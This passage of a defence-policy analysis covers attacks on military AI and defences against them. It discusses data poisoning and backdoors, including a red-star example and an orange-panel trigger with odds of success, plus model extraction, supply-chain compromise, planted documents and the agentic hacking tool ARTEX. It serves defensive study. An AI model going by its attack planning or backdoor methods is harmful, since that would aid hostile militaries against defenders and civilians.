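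The entries on computed patterns and repair times come from Zhang and colleagues. Those on stolen keys, exposed networks and noisy AI tools come from reports of hacking in 2026. The OC4 timescale and the entry on intrusions that last years before discovery come from RAND. The data-centre entry is based on the outages after the drone strikes in the Gulf.

The access entries for sensors, training data and captured drones follow a Modern War Institute article by three researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute. The article describes four kinds of attack on a model that recognises armoured vehicles. In its poisoning example, an enemy paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime so that the American model learns to associate armour with red stars. When war starts, the enemy removes the stars from its tanks and can paint them on civilian vehicles. The enemy would have to keep up the deception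 across its whole army for years, and older photographs of unmarked tanks would weaken the effect.

The article also describes a way to copy the model without capturing it. The enemy sends out different vehicles and watches which ones provoke a response. This is model extraction, but each query puts a vehicle at risk. The experiment on copying a model of handwritten digits used 2,500 queries, and no army will risk 2,500 vehicles to learn how a drone responds to them. Inflatable decoys would cost less, but even with them the method would probably reveal only a few simple rules, such as whether the model ignores vehicles under nets.

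### Getting in through a supplier

In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker corrupts a product or service before the real target receives it. Many customers may use the same supplier, so one success can reach all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) describes an attack on customers of the ConnectWise backup service that gave the attacker a route into more than 2,250 other organisations.

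A state can gain from this access without tampering with a product. A state's hackers spent a long time inside the engineering systems of F5, an American company whose network equipment many federal agencies use. TechTarget's *News brief* reports that they took source code, customer configurations and details of flaws that F5 had not yet made public. F5 found no evidence that the hackers had altered its software. They had good reason not to, because the stolen details could help them enter customers' networks later without making F5's products look suspicious.

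AI developers share even more material than most software companies. They download models, datasets and code that others have published. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) collects cases in which attackers exploited this. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Loading one could run the attacker's code. In late 2022, someone published a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a common tool for building models. Installation software downloaded this package instead of the real component, and it collected files and user details from developers' computers.

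These attacks put malicious software on a computer. Planting hidden behaviour in a model's weights would take more skill. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, point to research on one step where an attacker might do so. Engineers usually compress a model before putting it on a drone, for instance by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Researchers have made models that misbehave only after this compression. If an army tested the armoured-vehicle model on a large server and then compressed it for the drone, its tests could miss the fault.

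A shared base model, such as a commercial language model that the Pentagon customises, would reach more users than any single military system. RAND pairs each level of attacker with a level of security that should stop it. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below security level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. RAND's security levels concern theft, and an intruder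 who could copy a model's weights might still be unable to change the version that customers use.

### One state, two wars

Suppose a state plans to invade a neighbour in 18 months. It has to move 300 armoured vehicles through a valley in six hours, and the neighbour's drones use the armoured-vehicle model to direct artillery. The planners need their attack on the model to work on the day they choose, and they need to know before the column sets off whether it has worked.

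A backdoor could make every drone overlook any tank with an orange panel on its turret, but only if several steps succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the poisoned footage has a 50 per cent chance of getting into the training set, the backdoor has a 60 per cent chance of surviving later training, the neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of still using that model, and the drones have a 70 per cent chance of seeing the panel clearly. The chance that all four go right is about 17 per cent, which is too low for a sensible general to send a column into the valley. The attacker could test the panel in front of the neighbour's drones beforehand, but that might reveal the backdoor.

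The state will probably rely on jamming the drones' links and striking their control stations and servers, with nets, smoke and decoys against any drones still flying. The planners can tell when a transmitter goes silent. The neighbour will know at once who attacked it, but the invasion would reveal that anyway. The effect has to last only six hours. If the drones can find and attack tanks without a link, jamming will achieve less, and the state will need more disguise and air defence. Hackers who got into the neighbour's network months earlier could shut down its servers at the same time as the jamming and strikes. The backdoor might be worth trying, as long as the plan doesn't depend on it.

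Suppose the invasion stalls and the war lasts three years. The neighbour retrains its model every four weeks, and each new version defeats the invader's latest pattern. The invader needs a week to recover a crashed drone and read its weights, a week to compute and test a new pattern, and a week to repaint its vehicles, so each pattern works for only one week before the next retraining. If the neighbour starts retraining every three weeks, the patterns never work.

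A spy at the company that builds the model could change this by sending the invader each version two weeks before its release. The invader could then finish repainting on release day, and the pattern would work until the next update. In a long war, early access to the model may help the invader more than a better pattern would. This assumes that the invader can read the weights of captured drones and that retraining always defeats the old pattern. But the weights may be encrypted, and the old pattern may still work after retraining.

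Poisoning also becomes more practical in a long war, because the neighbour keeps training on new footage of the invader's vehicles. The invader still can't choose which footage the neighbour will use, so it would do better to combine poisoning with cheap nets than to rely on poisoning alone.

### What an intruder does once inside

An intruder in the neighbour's network could alter drone images before the model analyses them. But Smith and Ingram write that, once attackers have access, conventional cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones.

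Sabotage is easy for the attacker to confirm, since a server either responds or doesn't. Subtle manipulation requires knowledge of the model, and the intruder has to keep altering images for as long as the tanks need to stay hidden, which leaves more traces. The intruder may be able to hide a tank just as well without fooling the model, by deleting the detection before it reaches the analyst's screen. This works even if the neighbour retrained the model the day before.

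Spying is often better still, because an intruder who can change the images can probably also read the reports based on them, and so learn which tanks the neighbour has found, where its drones will fly next and how quickly its artillery responds. To protect that source, a state at peace would usually keep watching and save sabotage for a crisis. According to The National CIO Review (2026), the US cyber defence agency CISA advises operators of critical infrastructure to assume that attackers may already have access before a conflict begins.

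Manipulation makes most sense when the attacker wants the enemy to keep trusting its own system instead of sending out scouts. For example, an attacker who needs to hide one column for a few hours might accept the extra difficulty.

### Cheaper hacking in 2026

ARTEX, a free tool for testing computer security, appeared in July 2026, and attackers were soon using it. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as software that gives a language model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. A person still chooses the targets and can step in at important moments.

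Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including American defence companies. *CrowdStrike* (2026) estimates that the hackers compromised about 140 of them, including cases in which the company had only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers went on to work inside nine. A person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could issue more than 1,500.

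That is more than 37 times as many. If each member of a ten-person OC3 team ran one copy of ARTEX, the team could issue as many commands as about 375 people working by hand, well above the 100 people in RAND's definition of OC4. Many of an agent's commands are probably failed guesses, so these figures exaggerate the gain. Even so, the number of staff no longer separates the levels as well as it did in 2024, though legal cover, intercepted communications and expertise years ahead of public knowledge still separate them.

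The computing costs little. A single intrusion by Vapor Panda used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost $700 at an illustrative price of 50 cents per million. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* notes that the group may have paid less by running models on its own computers.

These savings apply mainly to poorly protected systems. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found such tools exploiting old weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, but no new flaws. In the most prominent suspected case involving American intelligence, hackers took data from a system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* says officials found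 no loss of classified material. American officials suspect China, which denies it. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the FBI's public alert about ARTEX didn't connect the tool to the breach. A military network with no internet connection remains a much harder target.

The companies around that network are easier to reach. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, including websites for partners and suppliers, and at using weaker companies to reach stronger ones. For the armoured-vehicle model, the obvious place to start is the contractor that labels the footage. ARTEX has made two routes in the table easier, entering an exposed network and compromising a supplier, but it doesn't help with physical attacks such as painting a tank.

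Fast attacks can also be easier to detect. The FBI found that some intrusions went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours, but that ARTEX produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms. That risk matters far less to a state that wants to disable a contractor's servers on the morning of an invasion than to a spy who hopes to stay for three years. Attackers can also combine stealth and speed. Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in which hackers broke in by hand, then waited two weeks before using an AI agent. The agent helped them take over the main administrator accounts within four days.

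### Who else can use these routes

Any armed group can use nets, decoys and smoke, or publish false material where developers may collect it. A weak state can also buy the means to break into networks. Britain's cyber agency says more than half of the world's states have bought hacking tools, according to iPress.ua's *Британія попереджає про нову еру кібератак на тлі розвитку штучного інтелекту*.

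AI is making network attacks possible for more attackers. In autumn 2026, a hacker used ARTEX to steal data from several South Korean financial firms. CrowdStrike thinks the motive was money, and iTnews reports that the hacker was probably one person in China rather than a confirmed state group. The FBI warns that people with minimal expertise can now run complex attacks on several targets at once. Attackers may not even have to pay for the AI themselves. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon found attackers using stolen access keys to pay for AI models, which then searched for more keys.

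A weaker state may not need a large success. Hackers linked to Iran affected water systems in the United States during the 2026 war. *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026) quotes David Liebenberg of the security group Cisco Talos as saying that AI makes it easier to start carrying out attacks and that even attacks that defenders stop quickly have a psychological effect. An intrusion at a military AI contractor could likewise make commanders distrust a model even if the intruders had not changed it.

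North Korea shows that a poor country can also attack through suppliers. It has placed workers in technology firms, and its hackers compromised Axios, a software package that developers download 100 million times a week. This depended less on wealth than on a patient intelligence service and years of practice, both of which most armed groups and small states lack.

Some attacks remain largely out of reach for non-state groups. Stealing weights from an isolated network would probably require methods that RAND considers feasible only for states. Producing a reliable computed pattern takes engineers, a test range and either the target model or a good copy. A militia might capture a drone intact but be unable to read the model inside, though it could sell the drone to a state that can. Criminal brokers already sell access to computer networks, and they advertised entry to 277 technology organisations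 in the period that CrowdStrike's 2026 report covers. A state that wants to reach a military supplier may be able to buy access from a gang that has no military aims of its own.

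## What defenders should protect first

Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to ask four questions about each of its AI systems: whether the opponent wants to interfere with the system or its mission, what the opponent could plausibly do to change the output, what resources that would take, and what the defender could do about it and with what resources. The answers depend on how the system supports the mission and how well the model has to perform.

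Defenders who first consider what the opponent would do can avoid paying to stop attacks that nobody would make. In the earlier toy example, the attacker did better by jamming the drones than by attacking their model, so a more robust model would save no missions. But if the defender made the drones immune to jamming and left the model alone, the attacker would switch to attacking the model and spoil 120 missions instead of 90. An army that gives its drones more autonomy to beat jamming should therefore secure the model at the same time.

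### A drone and a headquarters

An enemy at war wants to interfere with the model a drone uses to detect armoured vehicles, because those detections get the enemy's crews killed. It can do this cheaply with nets, decoys and jamming. Computing a pattern that fools the model requires a captured drone or a good copy of the model, plus weeks of work, and the next update may make the pattern useless.

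A drone's low price limits which defences are practical. Kunertova expects the trend towards cheaper warfare to make shielding and hardening difficult to add, because they cost money, add weight and reduce endurance. If a drone costs $1,000 and a thermal camera would add $2,000, the army might do better to buy two more drones. A software update adds no weight, so the first priority should be to notice quickly when the model is failing and replace it. Defenders should next guard the versions that the army has not yet released, since the enemy may recover the current one from a wreck, and then the labelled footage. Special defences against computed patterns can wait, except on drones that choose targets without an operator.

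A platform like Maven is worth attacking in peacetime too, because it holds intelligence and many units would act on its mistakes. An opponent could steal a user's access, corrupt a supplier's software, plant documents for the platform to process, or bomb a data centre. Breaking into a careless contractor might cost a few hundred dollars in computing, while breaking into an isolated network might take years. Someone who planted documents would also have trouble predicting how they would affect a commander's decisions.

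Remedies for a headquarters system can be heavy, and even expensive ones cost little per person when 100,000 people use it. The most valuable remedy is probably a rehearsed way to keep fighting without the platform, because it helps whether a hacker, a missile or a bad update causes the outage. The next priority is controls on who can enter the network, what suppliers can change and what AI tools can do on a user's behalf. But a fallback doesn't prevent theft, so access controls should come first if the platform's models contain secrets.

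The next priority is checking the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, and to have operators carefully review every such target at each stage. This may take fewer people than expected. If each target took an hour to check, the 13,000 targets that American forces struck with Maven's help in 38 days would have required about 342 hours of work a day, or 43 people on eight-hour shifts. Checking targets that were then rejected would add to that. Delay is a bigger problem than staffing, because a missile launcher can drive away within the hour.

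### What each measure takes from the attacker

The common protective measures work on different terms of the toy model.

| Measure | Effect on the attacker | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of weights and training data | Raises *C*, may lower *p* | Captured drones, attacks that transfer |
| Records of where data came from | Raise the cost of poisoning and the chance of blame, *q* | Staged scenes that the defender films itself |
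| Supplier checks | Lower *p* for backdoors | Faults the supplier hasn't found |
| Varied models | Lower *n* | Attacks that work on several models |
| Fast updates | Lower *t* | An attack timed for a decisive day |
| Monitoring in the field | Lowers *t*, may raise *q* | Attacks used only once |
| Manual fallbacks | Lower *V* | Theft |

Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting the weights and training data first. They acknowledge in a note that knowing them gave the attacker only a minor advantage in their experiment, and they advise weighing the drawbacks of secrecy against the harm. Secrecy probably helps most when a model was trained on data from unusual sensors or on rare footage, because an enemy's substitute model would resemble it less.

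The main public advice on records is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Its ten practices include keeping a log of data changes that people can add to but not erase from. *AI Data Security* also recommends that whoever creates or revises a dataset sign that version digitally. If a contractor's employee relabelled tanks as tractors, the signature would point to that employee's account. But a signature shows only that nobody has altered a file since it was signed. If an enemy drove harmless lorries under a distinctive frame past the army's own drones, the footage would pass every check because nobody had tampered with the file.

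The guidance also urges buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. A careful supplier could sign this in good faith and still deliver an undetected backdoor. The certificate is more useful for establishing who is responsible after a compromise and for getting suppliers to examine their sources.

Careful checks also slow updates. The NSA guidance calls for new testing whenever fresh data or user feedback enters a model. If an army can retrain a model in a week but then spends another week testing it, a known flaw remains in use for two weeks instead of one. One compromise is to deploy the patched model immediately and have people review more of its output until the tests are complete.

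Monitoring catches repeated attacks better than single ones. Suppose analysts review a random 1 per cent of the video clips in which the model found nothing. If an enemy hides tanks in 200 clips over a month, the chance that an analyst reviews at least one of those clips is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If the enemy needs to hide in only ten clips, the chance is about 10 per cent. The analyst must also see through the disguise, which is more likely with a computed pattern than with a good camouflage net. Decoys have a drawback for the attacker because, as Zhang and colleagues note, false alarms give the defender examples on which to retrain the model immediately.

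Manual fallbacks work only if people practise them. Kunertova recommends that NATO keep the ability to pass information over rehearsed secondary systems, instead of making a digital copy of every existing procedure. The training takes time away from the main platform, so commanders will be tempted to skip it while the platform works well.

### Two research programmes and few results

The usual American reference point is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its final report, from March 2021, opens with "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," as quoted in *AI SECURITY*, an excerpt from Siva Kumar and Anderson's 2023 book. The commission also warned that attacks were already affecting commercial machine learning. Siva Kumar and Anderson thought the government had since responded to the call to adopt AI, but that very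 few agencies or companies had invested in securing it.

They consider AI less secure than other computer systems. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, told them that an attack on an operating system should have less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. They say attacks on AI models succeed about half the time, even when the models are built to be robust. Such figures usually come from tests in which the attacker can edit the input directly, so they don't measure how often a physical attack, such as painting a tank to evade a drone, would succeed.

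The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the Pentagon, had already started work on the problem through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was meant to find defences against broad classes of attack and to test them in realistic scenarios.

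The programme's most visible results are free tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists a virtual test platform, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, a set of images for studying physical patches, and a collection of typical defences for researchers to practise on. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA also gave some tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, called the defences "state-of-the-art". Even if they were, that would not make them sufficient, since evasion was still an unsolved problem a year later.

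GARD's successor in practice is SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which is building a red team to attack military systems as an enemy would and find their weaknesses. The main difference is that GARD studied defences for models, while SABER attacks whole ground vehicles and drones in field conditions.

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes SABER's roughly two-year plan. The team would prepare for four months, attack unmanned ground vehicles for nine months, then repeat the exercises with drones and write up its methods. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said industry was already testing large language models but neglecting the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems. SABER fills that gap, but exercises with vehicles and drones won't show how well a headquarters platform resists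 planted documents.

In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said that no well-developed capability existed to test deployed battlefield AI for such weaknesses. DARPA's *SABER* adds that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown". Both statements helped DARPA justify SABER as a new programme, but they are consistent with the few field trials on record.

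The work is still at an early stage. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The announcement gives no results, and DARPA's descriptions of the programme give no attack success rates. Until such figures are published, the public has to judge fielded systems from experiments on other models.

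An American test described by Siva Kumar and Anderson shows why those are a poor substitute. The US Air Force trained an experimental model to detect surface-to-surface missiles, and it was 90 per cent accurate at first. In field testing, an official said, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. It had learned from missiles seen at an oblique angle and failed on vertical ones. No enemy was involved, and the Air Force never deployed the model. A red team that attacked it before the field test might have blamed its own attack for errors the model would have made anyway, so a useful test must also measure ordinary performance in the field.

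### What the law requires

The joint guidance on data is voluntary, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence suppliers to review it. Congress went further in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets Pentagon policy.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the defence secretary 180 days from 18 December 2025 to put in place a security policy for all the department's AI. The policy must address seven named threats, including model tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model extraction and supply-chain attacks. Camouflage and physical patches aren't among them. The list isn't exhaustive, but an official who addressed only the named threats could still field a drone that a painted tarpaulin can fool.

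Section 1512 also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on current practices, gaps and the risks of unauthorised AI software. This report could be the closest thing to a department-wide audit, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to publish it, or to run test attacks on any fielded system while preparing it.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), also from the U.S. Congress, requires a security framework for contractors that covers weights, training data, source code and the software used to evaluate models. It tells the secretary to write the requirements into procurement rules. Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do, and for the most capable systems it should approach the standard for national security networks. This resembles the reasoning in the four questions, because the secretary must consider both what attackers want and the drawbacks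 of the remedy, explicitly including slower development.

Testing standards will take longer. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the Pentagon has until June 2027 to complete a framework for assessing models, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want Congress and the Pentagon to pay for more testing in the meantime. They also point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover software that recommends targets to a person.

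A House subcommittee proposed closing that gap in May 2026. Its draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would extend the policy to systems that materially influence decisions to use force and set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department. Congress had not finished the act by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

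The same draft sets a target of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, and calls for adversarial testing and supply-chain assessments along the way. A month gives outside researchers little time to find a flaw before soldiers start using the model. But replacing models quickly also takes old flaws out of service and makes attackers study a new model each time. This helps more against evasion than against poisoning, because planted web pages can end up in the training data of every new version.

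Britain's steps include joining the data guidance and commissioning RAND's study for the Foreign Office. On the NATO side, Kunertova's study makes seven recommendations, including continuous AI training for commanders, operators and policymakers. It also recommends a code of conduct for dealing with technology companies, with rules for civilian software engineers who work in war zones. These are proposals to governments, and neither study is evidence of how well British or allied systems withstand attack.

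### Ordinary security or stronger models?

Kunertova argues that military AI has no weaknesses fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, and that people are its most vulnerable part. On this view, an army should spend first on resisting phishing, protecting accounts and keeping its staff's skills sharp. Turek disagrees about the weaknesses. He told DefenseScoop that AI inherits all the flaws of software but also has "unique classes of vulnerabilities". For example, a sticker can make a model classify a tank as a school bus, and a password policy would not prevent that.

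Kunertova could reply that soldiers have always tried to deceive sensors, and that RAND failed to hide a Jeep. This is a good argument about what to prioritize today, but it doesn't rule out the weakness. It also depends on people checking the output, which they do less as weapons become more autonomous.

Bastian takes a position between them. He told SIGNAL Media that work on AI security has been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the development process. He is criticizing laboratory research, including some of the kind that DARPA funded. But his point doesn't support relying on ordinary security alone, because an office that guards networks has no authority over physical surroundings, such as the appearance of a tank.

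The public incidents mostly support Kunertova's view. Better checks on software and access would have helped Binance, and a rule about checking sources might have stopped the report on the Chinese ship sooner. Only the tyres laid on Russian bombers required retraining a model quickly. But the sample is small and biased towards her view, because companies and governments notice stolen money and an aborted boarding more easily than a missed tank.

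The disagreement matters less when both sides are discussing the same system. At a headquarters, most plausible attacks pass through an employee, a supplier or a network, so ordinary security should get most of the money. Prompt injection is the main exception, because the planted text can arrive through a legitimate channel. When a drone flies over enemy territory, the enemy controls what it sees and may have a wrecked drone to examine, so the army needs people who can recognise a failing model and retrain it. Ordinary security still protects the drone's training data and its next version. An army with a limited budget should start with ordinary security, because the same spending also protects everything else on the network.

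Work on robust models should continue, even as a second priority. Zhang and colleagues want the Pentagon to follow the academic literature, where researchers openly publish most new attacks, and to reproduce the important ones. They replicated many published attacks but failed with others, and suspected that some papers had reported only their best examples. A small team that tests new claims would cost money, but it could also save money by showing which attacks a commander can ignore.

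### Red lines and shared reports

Better security can't settle what a government should do when a model fails in a crisis and nobody knows why. RAND's study for the Foreign Office recommends that governments treat attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. Its proposals include red lines, prepared responses and ways to communicate with rivals.

A red line deters only if the defender can tell that someone has crossed it. A ban on poisoning training data would be hard to enforce, because the victim may never find the altered records. Governments could more easily draw red lines around effects and places, such as a ban on interfering with nuclear early warning by any method. Both sides would benefit from that ban, since neither wants the other to mistake a software fault for the start of a nuclear attack.

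A communication channel has a similar limit. A government that asks a rival whether it caused a failure may get a lie, and asking tells the rival that something has failed. On the eve of an invasion, that information would help the attacker. The channel is most useful when the failure is an accident and both governments want to say so.

RAND also recommends sharing information with allies about threats, incidents, new techniques and the difficulty of identifying attackers. Pooled reports make a pattern easier to see. Suppose an army investigates 5 per cent of its model's missed detections closely enough to recognise an attack. If an enemy causes ten misses, the army has a 40 per cent chance of recognising the attack. If the same attack causes ten misses for each of five allies, the chance that at least one recognises it and can warn the others is 92 per cent. This assumes that the allies'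 models share the weakness and that each miss has an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing the attack.

Each shared report also describes a working attack, and every new reader might leak it. Allies could limit this danger by circulating the symptoms and the patch while sharing the attack pattern with only a few specialists. ExecutiveGov reports that the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan already promotes sharing AI threat information between US agencies.

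RAND also proposes a review after each significant incident to find the cause and assess the strategic effects. Frequent model updates make this harder because investigators need the exact version that failed and the data it was processing. An army that retrains its models every week would have to save each version, along with its inputs and logs, before replacing it.
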